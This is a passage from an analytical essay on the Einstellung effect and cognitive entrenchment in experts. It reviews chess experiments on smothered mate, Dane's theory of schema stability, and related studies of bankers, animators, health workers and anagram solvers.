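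This matters for flexibility because a slot can hold the one detail that changes what a player should do. Two positions might look the same to a club player, while a grandmaster's template records that the bishop is on a different square and links that to a different plan. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests that templates also help players look ahead, by letting them search among types of position as well as single moves. On this theory, training makes the link between situation and response more specific, so players should be less likely to apply a routine where it doesn't fit.

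Others doubt that familiar patterns fully explain experts' performance. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts place incoming information in a structure they have prepared in long-term memory, perhaps a mental board of 64 squares in chess. Gobet objects that rebuilding a full position after seeing it for five seconds would then allow only about 160 milliseconds per piece, much less time than experts need in other memory tasks. In a different challenge, described in the Psychonomic Society's *knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that part of experts' advantage comes from strategic ideas such as the "bad bishop", a bishop that shares its square colour with several of its own side's pawns. Two positions with a bad bishop may share no visible pattern. If experts rely partly on ideas this abstract, their knowledge might apply to situations that look quite new.

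By contrast, the two theories of practice from the previous section, ACT-R and Logan's instance theory, predict that the solution that has worked most often will usually come to mind first and be hard to avoid. The chunk and template theories allow this too, since players have met the familiar pattern in more settings and can reach it by more routes. But under these theories, a rare pattern can still come to mind first when it exactly fits the details of the position.

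### Ratings and the first chess experiments

Chess suits this question because it measures skill unusually well. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rises when a player does better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected share of the points from a game between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

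A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and a player rated 600 points above is expected to score 97%. Bilalić and colleagues take the average rating as 1500 and the standard deviation as 200, so a player at 2100 is three standard deviations above average. They classify players rated 2000 to 2200 as candidate masters, 2200 to 2400 as masters, 2400 to 2500 as international masters, and above 2500 as grandmasters.

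Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jar experiments to chess in 1990. Twelve players first solved four positions using smothered mate, a famous sequence that most players learn early. It wins the game by checkmate, an attack that the king can't escape. The next position allowed smothered mate and also two shorter wins. Ten of the twelve players missed both shorter wins. Half the players then practised one of them, half practised the other, and everyone saw the position again. Each group found the win it had practised but missed the other.

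In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players saw positions with a familiar good move and a less familiar better one. They chose the better move 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. A matched group of six saw nearly the same positions, but with one piece shifted so that the familiar move no longer worked. This group answered correctly 69% of the time.

Saariluoma explains this by how players reduce a game to a manageable size. Where a computer would generate millions of possibilities, a person considers between ten and a hundred moves, all organised around a few remembered themes. Players use a theme to decide which moves matter, so they don't examine moves outside it. A chess column in The Independent says that once the ritual of smothered mate has started, "our minds cannot tear themselves away". The column also concedes that a player who has found one mate has little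 reason to look for a shorter one. Shulman defended people who solve jar problems the long way on the same grounds.

The two players who escaped the trap the first time were a master and the only grandmaster. That hinted at an effect of skill, but two people are weak evidence. Saariluoma had also asked for a mate as fast as possible, which discouraged players from looking further, and only three of the players were rated above 2100.

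### The long mate and the short one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested that hint. They recruited 34 strong players from clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and from a Bosnian team championship, and gave them a position with two ways to force mate. They used no practice problems because players at this level already knew smothered mate well. They asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

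Both solutions begin when White's queen gives check and Black's king retreats into the corner. In the familiar solution, a knight then checks the king, which steps back out. The knight moves again so that it and the queen both give check, and the king has to return to the corner. White then moves the queen next to the king. The knight protects the queen, so the king can't take it and a black rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's only way out, and the knight gives mate on the fifth move.

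The optimal solution takes three moves. After the first check, the queen moves sideways to a square near the corner and threatens to take the pawn in front of the king. Black cannot stop White from mating on the next move.

Players who missed the short mate then saw a one-solution version of the problem. The only change was that a black bishop now guarded the square the knight needed, so smothered mate failed but the short mate still worked. Another 24 players, from average strength to good club standard, saw only this version. The results below are from this experiment and a second one that used four other positions.

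| Players | Average Elo, first experiment | Familiar solution available? | Found the short mate | Found the best move, average of four positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 2443 | yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 2305 | yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A players | 1895 | no | 63% | 91% |
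| Class B players | 1677 | no | 13% | 66% |
| Class C players | 1506 | no | 0% | 47% |

Every player who missed the short mate in the first version found it once the familiar mate was gone, so none of them lacked the knowledge. They also avoided the more serious failure seen in the jar problems, where people stay stuck after the old method stops working. Bilalić and colleagues remark that it would have been very surprising if strong players could not find a mate in three.

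The lower half of the table shows the size of the effect. International masters who could see smothered mate did about as well (50%) as class A players who couldn't (63%). Masters did about as well as class B players, and candidate masters did as badly as class C players. Each pair is roughly 600 rating points, or three standard deviations, apart, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to win almost every ordinary game.

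These percentages come from small groups. The 18% of masters is two of eleven people, and the 13% of class B players is one of eight. Candidate masters and class C players both scored zero, but much weaker players would have too, so the match between the two groups is less exact than it looks.

Other strong players did not expect this result. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve experts and asked how many players of each rank would find the short one. The experts guessed 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One said that "no Master would miss" it. The experts already knew the answer, which makes most puzzles look easier. But researchers who review a colleague's choice of method after someone has found a better one are in much the same position.

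The rise in success with rank supports the flexible-expert view, and so does a result that Bilalić and colleagues report in a footnote. They also gave the original position to several players below candidate master, and none of them found the short mate that candidate masters had missed. If experience made people less flexible, some of these less practised players might have found it.

### Positions from ordinary play

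Smothered mate is so famous that it might hold players' attention more than ordinary moves would. The second experiment therefore used five positions closer to normal play, three of them from Saariluoma. A different group of 36 experts had up to five minutes to look for the best move in each.

Four of the five positions gave the results in the last column of the table, and the ranks that performed alike were again about three standard deviations apart. Every expert who missed the best move again found it when the familiar one was no longer possible. The fifth position was easier. With both moves available, all the experts solved it, including the candidate masters, but fewer than half the class C players did. So whether a player gets stuck depends on how hard the better move is for that player, and a problem that traps a candidate master may be easy for a grandmaster.

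In one of the four positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss. Only 13% of candidate masters found the right move there. Among grandmasters and international masters, 75% did, their lowest rate in any of the four positions. The twelve experts again overestimated their colleagues. Averaged over the four positions, they expected 73% of candidate masters to succeed, but 35% did.

On average across the four positions, 50% of the strongest group, 25% of masters and 9% of candidate masters saw the best move at once. The remaining cases are a better test of flexibility, because those players had to find the best move after thinking of something else first. Excluding the position where nobody saw the best move first, the strongest group found it in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

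All the theories of practice can explain those recoveries, but some have more trouble explaining the immediate successes. In the previous section's race between memory traces, a single trace takes 40 seconds on average to come to mind. Suppose a candidate master has 40 traces of the familiar solution and 2 of the optimal one, and a grandmaster has ten times as many of each. Both players have a 40/42, or 95%, chance of thinking of the familiar solution first, because that chance depends only on the ratio of the traces. But the candidate master has a 33% chance of recalling the optimal solution within eight seconds, while the grandmaster has a 98% chance. More experience of the same mixture of positions would therefore help people recover without making them any more likely to think of the optimal solution first.

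Bilalić and colleagues conclude that templates fit the results better, because a small detail of the position can lead straight to the rarer move. That may be right, but they chose the "familiar" moves based on what an average player would probably spot. A grandmaster may have seen the better move so often that it was the familiar one, in which case any of the theories could explain the results.

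### Eight seconds of looking

In both experiments, every player who settled for the familiar solution had first looked for a better one. These players searched at least as long as players of the same rank who found the better solution. In the first experiment, grandmasters found the short mate after a median of seven seconds, while the masters and candidate masters who missed it searched for eight. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that effort does not explain the difference, and the times do show that the grandmasters did not succeed by trying harder.

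It doesn't show what would have happened if the others had kept looking. When the familiar mate was no longer available, the international masters who had missed the short one took an average of 23 seconds to find it, the masters 44 seconds and the candidate masters 120 seconds. Anyone who needs two minutes to find a move and stops after eight seconds will probably miss it, whether or not another idea interferes. If search times vary at random in the same way as the memory traces above, a player who needs *T* seconds on average has a 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*) chance of finding the move within *t* seconds. For the times these players spent, the formula gives 32% for international masters, 17% for masters and 6% for candidate masters. The actual success rates were 50%, 18% and 0%.

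With so few players, the close match could be partly luck. The averages come only from players who had already failed once, so these players were probably slower than others of their rank. The averages also include the time they took to realize that smothered mate no longer worked. But the players had just studied almost the same board, which should have made them faster. Still, the calculation suggests that stopping early could explain much of the effect, even if nothing obstructed the search itself.

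This would still be an Einstellung effect, because the players stopped once they had an answer, but it would change how to interpret the three standard deviations. The weaker players had no answer yet and unlimited time, so they had every reason to keep going. The comparison would then measure how much worse a strong player does after finding a good-enough answer and checking it briefly, and checking for longer might recover more of that loss.

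Brief checking is also normal in chess. According to Raab, a 2022 study found that expert players think of only a few options and often pick the first. The players in the smothered-mate experiment, however, had been told to look for the shortest win. They said they were searching for it, but Bilalic and McLeod (2014) found that such reports did not help explain why the search failed, so they recorded players' eye movements.

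### A plan that fails and then works again

The simplest objection to the flexible-expert view is that the grandmasters just knew the better move well. Bilalić and colleagues more or less accept this explanation. In their account, a grandmaster, unlike a candidate master, has used the optimal solution often enough for it to come to mind in a few seconds. The grandmasters' apparent flexibility may then just be knowledge of two methods instead of one.

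The third experiment was an attempt to even out that knowledge. The twelve players (five grandmasters, four masters and three candidate masters) all specialised in the same line of play. They had up to ten minutes for each of three positions. In the first, Black should push a particular pawn to gain control of the dark squares. In the second, a white bishop stands one square away from its usual place, so the push fails and Black needs another plan. Specialists know both positions, and all twelve players solved them.

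In the third position, the bishop was still on the square that had just made the push wrong, but a white knight was now too far away to help White exploit it, so the push was right again. Four of the five grandmasters found the push, and nobody else did. If rank made no difference, the chance that all four successful players would be grandmasters would be about 1%.

Most of the other players considered the pawn push but judged it bad and dropped it. The grandmasters disliked it too, but they were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the push, examined it more closely and noticed what the knight's new position had changed.

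This answers part of the objection. Everyone knew the plan and its standard exception, so the grandmasters' success did not depend on having met the right move more often. But the grandmasters may have known more about how such positions turn out. Bilalić and colleagues say that the best players evaluated the position better and that evaluation depends heavily on knowledge. The experiment also had no group that saw only the third position. That position was very hard, so masters might have failed it even if nothing had prejudiced them against the push.

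In the first two experiments, players stuck with a familiar solution, but here they stuck with a familiar reason for rejecting one. Researchers in a field can make both mistakes. They may keep using a method out of habit, or ignore one because it failed years ago under conditions that no longer hold.

All three experiments had small samples. Only six grandmasters tried the smothered-mate position, and although all six succeeded, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 60%. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the ranks and estimated a typical grandmaster's success rate at 64%. The trend across ranks is better supported than the grandmasters' perfect score, because it appeared with different players and different positions. Even the most famous players can miss "easy" wins. Nigel Short, one of the world's leading grandmasters at the time, missed a string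 of them in a single game, according to The Independent's column.

Larger studies are possible. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, from a separate laboratory, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) recruited 63 players, from candidate masters to the world elite, for *Intuition in chess*, a study of how experts judge positions at a glance. Repeating the smothered-mate experiment with many more players and a minimum search time of, say, two minutes would show how much of the effect depends on players stopping their search early.

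### Knowledge that fits one puzzle and not another

Bilalić and other colleagues later studied a puzzle that needs chess knowledge but isn't chess. The solver imagines a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed and must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Many people start placing dominoes in their heads, which doesn't solve the puzzle. Harvey Mudd College gives a short proof that the dominoes can't cover the board. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour. Diagonally opposite corners are the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

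Chess players solved this puzzle more often than other people. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, a review of research on insight, adds that they were also faster and more certain of the answer, though they felt less surprise and pleasure on finding it. The chess players had no such advantage on a puzzle about rearranging eight coins, where knowing chess doesn't help.

This is nearly the reverse of Wiley's experiment with baseball fans, whose knowledge led them to a wrong word. Chess players' knowledge draws their attention to the colours of the squares, which solvers need to notice. In both cases, performance depended on whether people's knowledge happened to fit the puzzle. If chess training made people more flexible thinkers in general, the players should also have done better with the coins.

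Bilalić and colleagues write in the 2008 paper that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more". That is probably sound advice for chess, where the better move usually belongs to a stock of ideas that stronger players know more thoroughly. The rules never change, and centuries of play have left few good methods undiscovered. But a safety researcher who meets a new kind of AI system may need a method that nobody has used yet, and more practice with existing methods would not bring it to mind sooner. The behaviour of the four grandmasters in the third experiment could still carry over. They were dissatisfied with every plan they had and returned to one they had rejected, which they could do only because they recognised that the other plans were not good enough.

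Some evidence also comes from bushfire fighting, where problems are less tidy than in chess. Bilalić and colleagues discuss a study in which expert firefighters made opposite predictions about how the same fire would spread, depending on how the researchers presented the problem. One senior expert resolved the contradiction that confused the rest. This fits the chess results, though it is again a single person. Bilalić and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from James Reason's 1990 work on accidents, in which experienced operators, including controllers at nuclear power stations, kept to well-practised routines after a malfunction had made those routines wrong.

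Neither example shows whether the people who coped had more experience or more skill, and the chess experiments don't separate the two either. Elo ratings measure results, and a candidate master of sixty may have played for far longer than a grandmaster of twenty-five, so the finding that higher-rated players are harder to trap does not imply that more experienced players are. #SciComm from the Frozen North's *Science of Chess* (2024) also cautions that extreme experts may use quite different mental processes from ordinary players when assessing a position. Safety research has no rating scale, and people tend to judge expertise there by years of work, publications and reputation. None of these would show whether a researcher is more like the grandmasters, who all found the short mate, or the candidate masters, who all missed it.

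## Dane's view that entrenchment depends on surroundings and attention

The bridge and tax experiments suggest that experience makes people rigid, but in the chess experiments the strongest players were the least rigid. A theory that fits both results must explain why experts differ from one another, as well as from beginners. Erik Dane, who studies how people think at work, offered one in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010). Dane accepts that people tend to lose flexibility as they gain expertise, but he argues that the loss also depends on their surroundings and on where they direct their attention, so an expert can avoid much of it.

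### What makes a schema stable

Dane defines cognitive entrenchment as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". A domain is a field such as tax law or chess, and a stable schema resists change. A schema can be stable whether or not it is correct. A doctor with accurate, settled knowledge of measles is entrenched by this definition, but that would be a problem only if measles changed.

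Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, summarises Dane's explanation of how entrenchment develops. As novices become experts, their schemas grow larger, more detailed and more accurate, and the ideas in them become more closely connected. Years of practice then reinforce these schemas. Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, quote Dane as attributing the schemas' stability "at least in part" to how often experts use them.

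The connections probably matter because changing one idea can mean changing others. If one idea turns out to be wrong, a person with five ideas has at most four others to check, while a person with fifty could have up to 49. The expert bridge players faced something like this when the rule about who leads changed, because so many of their plans relied on the old rule.

Frequent use could make an expert's estimate slow to change. Suppose a doctor has seen 1,000 patients with a certain rash, and 800 of them had the same infection. The infection then becomes rarer, and only 10 of the next 50 patients have it. If the doctor gives every case equal weight, the estimate falls only from 80% to 77% (810 out of 1,050), although the true figure is now about 20%. A new colleague who has seen only the last 50 patients would estimate 20%.

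Dane argues that entrenchment harms problem solving, adaptation and the production of new ideas. Problem solving suffers through the Einstellung effect, since an expert who has settled on the best way to solve a problem may not look for another. For adaptation, Dane cites the bridge and tax experiments. Trinh adds that the novices in the tax experiment, students on an introductory course, learned the new rules quickly and improved. New ideas presumably suffer because people make them from what they already know, and a fixed set of connections tends to yield the same combinations.

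Entrenchment and the Einstellung effect are still different. A student who has just solved five jar problems by the same long method has no entrenched schema for jars, yet usually misses the shortcut. A grandmaster's schema could be extremely stable and contain both the smothered mate and the shorter one. Stability makes a schema hard to change, but the smothered-mate position required only choosing the better of two mates the players already knew. The chess results are therefore weak evidence against Dane, and bridge played with a changed rule comes closer to testing his idea.

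### An expert at each extreme

Trinh describes Dane's two ways of reducing entrenchment. Experts can work in a changing environment within their domain or give more attention to tasks outside it.

The doctor's calculation shows how surroundings might affect entrenchment. Suppose the doctor has spent years dealing with outbreaks of new diseases and has learned to rely on only the last 100 patients. Of these, 40 of the 50 seen before the change had the infection, as did 10 of the 50 seen afterwards, so the estimate is 50%. That is still wrong, but much less so than 77%. When nothing changes, the habit makes the estimate less accurate, because an estimate from 100 patients is typically off by about four percentage points, and one from 1,000 by just over one.

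Attention to outside matters could loosen an expert's schema either by reducing how often the expert uses it or by supplying ideas that the domain lacks. If reduced use is the reason, a year off doing nothing in particular should loosen the schema about as much as a year spent learning another trade, but if outside ideas are the reason, the year off should have little effect.

Dane gave his own example a year later, in *Changing the tune of academic writing* (2011). He argues that much academic prose is stilted and overqualified because institutional pressures lead scholars to become entrenched in one style. He suggests that they write for readers outside universities, write creatively and read widely.

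Two hypothetical experts illustrate the extremes. One is an accountant who has prepared the same tax return for the same kind of small shop for 25 years, under rules that barely changed, and whose only hobby is reading about accounting. The other is a doctor who has moved from one epidemic to the next for 25 years and builds boats at weekends with people who know nothing about medicine. If a basic principle of each field changed, Dane's theory implies that the accountant would have more trouble. An accountant who builds boats should fall between them, as should an epidemic doctor who thinks only about medicine. Comparing those two would show whether surroundings or attention matters more.

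### Theory reported as a finding

Dane's paper makes a theoretical argument based on other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment. Popular accounts often make this unclear. For example, Adam Grant, a Wharton professor and popular science author, writes in a passage reproduced on Quotewise that Dane "finds" that people become more entrenched as they gain expertise. The evidence in that passage comes from the bridge and tax experiments, which other researchers published about twenty years before Dane's paper.

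Law Department Management Blog, which is for company lawyers, is more careful. Its post *The more lawyers become experts, possibly, the less cognitively flexible they become* calls Dane's article "theory-based" and quotes its wording, "as expertise is acquired, flexibility may be lost". The article has more than 500 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Yet in 2019 Trinh wrote that nobody had tested the two conditions or measured entrenchment in an organisation. By then, researchers had published several studies that bear on the theory less directly.

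### Bankers on bank boards

The largest of these is about American community banks. In *When experts become liabilities* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik asked whether a bank is safer with more bankers among its directors. They counted directors as domain experts if their main professional experience was in banking. They describe the results in *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016).

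Almandoz and Tilcsik followed 1,307 banks from 1996 to 2012. Boards had ten directors on average, and most had at least two bankers. Across the whole sample, the share of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with whether a bank survived. But among banks facing high uncertainty, those with a higher share of bankers were more likely to fail. The researchers looked at three sources of uncertainty: rapid growth, lending in unusual markets and intense local competition.

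Almandoz and Tilcsik suggest three causes. The first is entrenchment. Chief executives they interviewed spoke of the "baggage" of a banking career and of how hard it was for a board full of bankers to look at a situation afresh. The second is overconfidence. One chief executive said that bankers "reach for loans a little bit more" because they trust their background, and Almandoz and Tilcsik found that expert directors strongly believed that "almost every deal is doable". The third is too little disagreement, because directors from other professions deferred to colleagues with long banking careers.

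The record of failures can't separate these causes, and the evidence for entrenchment comes from the interviews. A board that is eager to lend will also tend to make its bank grow faster, so rapid growth may be partly the board's own doing, as may lending in unusual markets. Local competition is harder for a board to bring about, so this problem affects it least of the three conditions.

*Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons*, a study of the financial crisis, gives more direct evidence about how individuals think. It found that under uncertainty, people with financial expertise processed information worse than people without it. This makes it less likely that the bank result only reflects how boards behave as groups, but overconfidence could explain the poor processing just as well as entrenchment could.

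### Animators and inventors

Mannucci and Yong (2018), in *The differential impact of knowledge depth and knowledge breadth on creativity*, studied careers in Hollywood animation. They proposed that people's knowledge becomes more rigid over their careers. Specialised knowledge (depth) should therefore help most early on, when people still need to build up complex knowledge, and knowledge of many areas (breadth) should help most later, when they need flexibility. The data supported both predictions.

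According to Bdaily's *Why building knowledge hinders innovation* (2016), Mannucci did an earlier version of the research as a doctoral student. That version covered 35 years at studios such as Pixar, Disney and DreamWorks, and measured the creativity of core team members by the awards they won.

The pattern fits Dane's idea that attention to other matters keeps experts flexible, but Mannucci and Yong assumed the growing rigidity and did not measure it. The pattern could also arise because people's jobs in film change over their careers. A young animator may succeed by drawing one thing extremely well, while an older one who has become a director has to judge the story, the music and the drawing together. Breadth would then help older people even if their minds were as flexible as ever. Breadth isn't always an advantage. Writing for London Business School, Mannucci warns that too many possibilities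 can be as paralysing as writer's block.

IESE, a Spanish business school, describes contrasting evidence from patents. Cassiman and Anckaert found that inventors who used their own accumulated knowledge of a field, building on their earlier patents and research, produced technologies with more impact and more novelty than inventors who relied on other people's work. They measured impact by later citations, whether a patent was among the most cited 10% in its field, and how many years its owner kept renewing it. They counted a patent as novel if it combined technical elements that nobody had combined before.

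This is evidence against the simple claim that deep experience reduces new ideas. It is weaker evidence against Dane's view, because an inventor can combine known parts in new ways for decades without revising any basic belief about how those parts work. Inventors with a successful line of research also have more of their own work to build on, so some of the advantage may come from their having been better inventors from the start.

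### Health workers who rate themselves as experts

Trinh's own study looked at individual employees in a large health services organisation in the American Midwest. Of the 83 who took part, 57 had complete data and at least two colleagues who roughly agreed about them, which gave 118 raters in all. Participants rated their own expertise and how well they adapted at work, and their colleagues rated them on both.

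Because people who think well of someone tend to rate that person highly on everything, Trinh added a third measure, the Learning Flexibility Index. Participants thought of eight kinds of situation, such as starting something new, and ranked four ways of responding to each: rely on feelings, imagine possibilities, analyse, or be practical. The index measures how much the ranking varies from one situation to the next. If S₁ to S₄ are the total ranks that the four responses receive over the eight situations, the index is 1 − *W*, where

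*W* = (12 × (S₁² + S₂² + S₃² + S₄²) − 19,200) / 3,840.

Someone who always gives the same order has totals of 32, 24, 16 and 8. The squares of these totals add up to 1,920, so *W* is 1 and the index is 0. If someone's preferences balance out completely, all four totals are 20, so *W* is 0 and the index is 1. The average participant scored 0.68.

The table shows the change in each measure of flexibility associated with a one-point increase in expertise on a seven-point scale, adjusted for the participant's sex.

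| | Learning Flexibility Index (0 to 1) | Adaptability, self-rated (1 to 7) | Adaptability, rated by colleagues (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, self-rated | −0.07 | +0.36 | −0.08 |
| Expertise, rated by colleagues | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.80 |

Only three of these figures, −0.07, +0.36 and +0.80, are statistically significant. Trinh discounts the two positive ones because in each case the same people rated both qualities. Trinh concludes that self-described experts believe they are adaptable but show less flexibility on the index.

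That may be true, but self-ratings of expertise had a correlation of only 0.10 with colleagues' ratings, which had no significant link with the index. The negative result may therefore be about having a high opinion of one's own knowledge. The average self-rating was 6.4 out of 7, so the study mostly compared confident people with very confident ones.

The index also differs somewhat from Dane's concept. It covers how people approach situations in general, whereas entrenchment is specific to one domain. And a person who begins every task by analysing it would score low even if that were the right way to start each time.

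### Unable to change, or unwilling?

Trinh thinks motivation explains part of the rigidity. Experts are under pressure to look competent, so they come to care about proving their ability and avoiding failure, which Trinh calls a performance goal orientation. Someone with a learning goal orientation cares about acquiring new skills, and a person can have both orientations. Trinh expected learning goals and humility to protect experts from the effects of performance goals, and found that humility did so more consistently. Among experts who described themselves as humble, those with more expertise seemed more flexible to their colleagues.

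The evidence for this is weak. Trinh tested 18 versions of the model with 90% confidence intervals, so we would expect one or two to look significant by chance even if there were no real effects. Performance goals also had no correlation with the index and a positive correlation (0.28) with colleagues' ratings of adaptability. If those goals made experts rigid, both correlations should have been negative.

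Phan and Ngu argue that familiar methods also save mental effort, which is another reason to keep using them. For example, a student who knows chemistry well can skip some of the steps in a calculation and solve it in two steps. A related paper, *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* (2021), argues that people may cling to a course of action because certainty is comfortable. Both papers are conceptual, like Dane's, and report no data.

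An experiment could tell these explanations apart. Experts who are protecting a reputation should change their minds more readily when nobody will find out. Those who want certainty should change once someone shows them that the new method is safe. Entrenched experts should still have trouble under both conditions, because their understanding of the problem is what limits them. Dane's academics who write stilted prose would be a good group to test. If they write plainly in letters to friends, their stilted prose is probably due more to writing for journals than to their schemas.

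Researchers also use "entrenchment" for something more temporary than Dane does. Lieberman, Amir and Carmon (2023) define it as how easily the way of doing a tedious task comes to mind, and propose that it grows with repetition. Psychologists generally find that ideas come to mind more easily when people have used them often or recently. A method could therefore come easily to a student who has just used it to solve five jar problems, but the habit might wear off by the following week. Dane means the stability of a schema, which should last through a holiday, so a study that measured only how easily a method came to mind would not have measured entrenchment in his sense.

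### What would count against the theory

Dane's view can easily explain a flexible expert, since one can usually find something that changes in the person's job or some interest outside it. Rigid experts in changing fields ought to be a problem for the view, and several of the usual examples involve such experts.

The football manager José Mourinho is one case that doesn't fit Dane's view. Phan and Ngu discuss him because he won more than 25 titles and then, according to his critics, kept to training methods and defensive tactics that younger coaches had overtaken. But those critics also point out that top-level football changes constantly, so by Dane's first condition he should have stayed flexible. Commentators do tend to pick people at the peak of their success for this kind of story, though, and most people do worse after a peak. Tax law also changes often, yet Dane cites the accountants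 in the tax experiment as examples of inflexibility. The bankers on bank boards did the most harm in uncertain conditions, where they should have been least entrenched.

The theory can account for all three with some adjustment. The accountants may have been used to new rates and thresholds but had trouble with a different kind of rule. The bankers may have formed their schemas in calmer decades, before their banks got into difficulty. These replies are reasonable, but they require a stricter definition of "changing environment". The definition has to specify whether it means the environment people learned in or the one they work in now, and whether small changes count as much as deep ones. The same problem arises with an AI safety researcher who has worked on many generations of language models, since that work could count as constant change or as long practice with one kind of system.

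Dane's reasoning seems to favour the environment in which people learned, because using the schema there would have fixed it or kept it loose. It might be possible to test this with the bank data. If it is right, directors who spent their careers in volatile markets should do less harm under uncertainty than directors from quiet ones. If the two groups did equal harm, that would be evidence against the first condition, that entrenchment depends on surroundings.

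A proper test would also need to measure stability separately from performance, which none of the organisational studies did. The card-sorting task that Ormerod and colleagues gave to teachers and exam designers comes closer, because it showed how readily people could reorganise what they knew. A researcher could ask experts to draw the connections between the main ideas in their field, give them information that should change some of those connections, and ask again a month later. The share of outdated connections still in the second drawing would be a rough measure of entrenchment.

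People who like change may choose varied jobs and unusual hobbies, so comparing existing experts would not fully settle whether surroundings affect entrenchment. A large employer could randomly assign recruits to varied or repetitive work for several years, then change a basic rule for everyone. The results would count strongly against Dane's theory if both groups kept the same number of outdated connections, or if people with more stable schemas adapted as well as the rest.

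## What chess players look at, and when they give up a familiar idea

Dane's theory concerns schemas that stay stable for years, but a schema can also mislead someone within seconds of coming to mind. The chess players who missed the short mate said they were looking for a mate shorter than the familiar one, and they found it easily when the board was slightly different. Researchers disagree about why they missed it, and about whether people drop a familiar idea once it has clearly failed.

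### Seven squares on the board

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the players' eye movements to check their account of their own search. Their review two years later, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes the method most fully. The players were candidate masters. One group saw the position with both mates, and another saw the version in which a black bishop stops the smothered mate.

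The researchers measured how long each player looked at seven squares. Three matter for the smothered mate but not for the short one, including the square where White gives up the queen. The other four matter only for the short mate, including the square to which the queen moves sideways and two squares where it can then give mate. Since some players took longer than others, the researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately and divided the rest of each player's time into four equal periods.

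Everyone in the one-solution group found the short mate. No one in the two-solution group did, though they all said they had looked for a shorter mate after spotting the familiar one. In every period, their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares of the short mate. Players in the one-solution group divided their time about equally between the two sets of squares at first, then concentrated on those of the short mate shortly before they announced it.

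Any chess player would pay some attention to the three smothered-mate squares, because one of them holds Black's king and players look at a king they are trying to trap. But the one-solution group saw the king on the same square and did not favour the three squares, so the difference between the groups needs another explanation.

Bilalić and McLeod give more detail in *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, a popular article in Scientific American. Five players looked at the board with both mates. When the researchers later told them that the short mate had been there too, one said "No, it is impossible" and insisted that it must have been a different problem. The article also claims that people under the effect's influence "literally do not see" certain details. That claim is stronger than the data support, because the players did look at the important squares a little, and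 people can see a square without looking straight at it.

### How attention could keep an idea going

Bilalić and colleagues explain the result as a loop. A familiar pattern activates the player's schema for the smothered mate. The schema directs attention to the squares that matter for that mate, so the player takes in more information about it than about anything else. Because the smothered mate does work, this information makes the schema seem right. The player therefore keeps looking at the same squares, while believing the search is open-minded.

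Even a moderate bias could have a large effect if finding the better move requires noticing several things together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player sees the short mate only after looking at its squares three times in a row, and that each look is independent of the last. If 20% of looks go to those squares, the chance that a given three looks in a row all land there is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the familiar idea reduces the share to 5%, the chance falls to 0.0125%, 64 times smaller.

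The recordings fit the loop but don't establish it. If each pass strengthens the schema, the bias should grow for a while, but the main finding is that it lasted, which a constant bias would do too. It's also unclear whether looking at the wrong squares caused the failure or was only a symptom of it. People tend to look at what they are thinking about, and players in the one-solution group may already have found the answer when their eyes settled on its squares. An experimenter could test this by briefly lighting up the squares of the short mate. If players miss the mate because they look in the wrong place, drawing their eyes to those squares should help them find it.

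The players' reports may also have been true. Someone who already has a mate in five might try to find a quicker version of it, which would mean looking at the same squares. The players would then have been searching, as they said, but only among variations on the smothered mate.

In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found this kind of search in the water-jar task. They asked one group to think aloud, which the 2010 review had suggested to learn why people fail the one-solution problem. Participants who got stuck on that problem kept trying variations of the old method. The effect was about as strong in a group that worked silently, so thinking aloud probably didn't produce the pattern.

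### A familiar word in the way

If the loop depends on where people look, a familiar idea should hold their gaze, but Ellis and Reingold (2014) found something different in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*. They gave 60 undergraduates 72 word puzzles, each with three letters together in the middle of the screen and three single letters around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the others. For *touch*, the middle letters might be CUT, which is a word, or TCU, which isn't.

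When the middle letters formed a word, students took an average of 15.3 seconds to find the answer, compared with 13.4 seconds when they didn't. Students solved 52% of the puzzles with a word and 54% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the middle letters formed a word, students spent less time on them at each visit and more time on the single letters. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easier to hold in memory, so students could look elsewhere while thinking about it. Students may have spent longer on the single letters because it is hard to fit a new letter into something that already looks complete.

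So familiar material can slow people down without holding their gaze. The loop explanation could still be right if "attention" includes what people hold in mind, but then eye tracking would be a poor way to test it.

However, the anagram result only partly challenges the chess study. The eye-movement measures for words and non-words come from puzzles that students solved, while the chess players with the strong bias were the ones who failed. It's also doubtful that this is an Einstellung effect as the term is used here, because *cut* is just a familiar arrangement of letters that the student has to break up, not a solution to anything.

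### Slower on a board they had already seen

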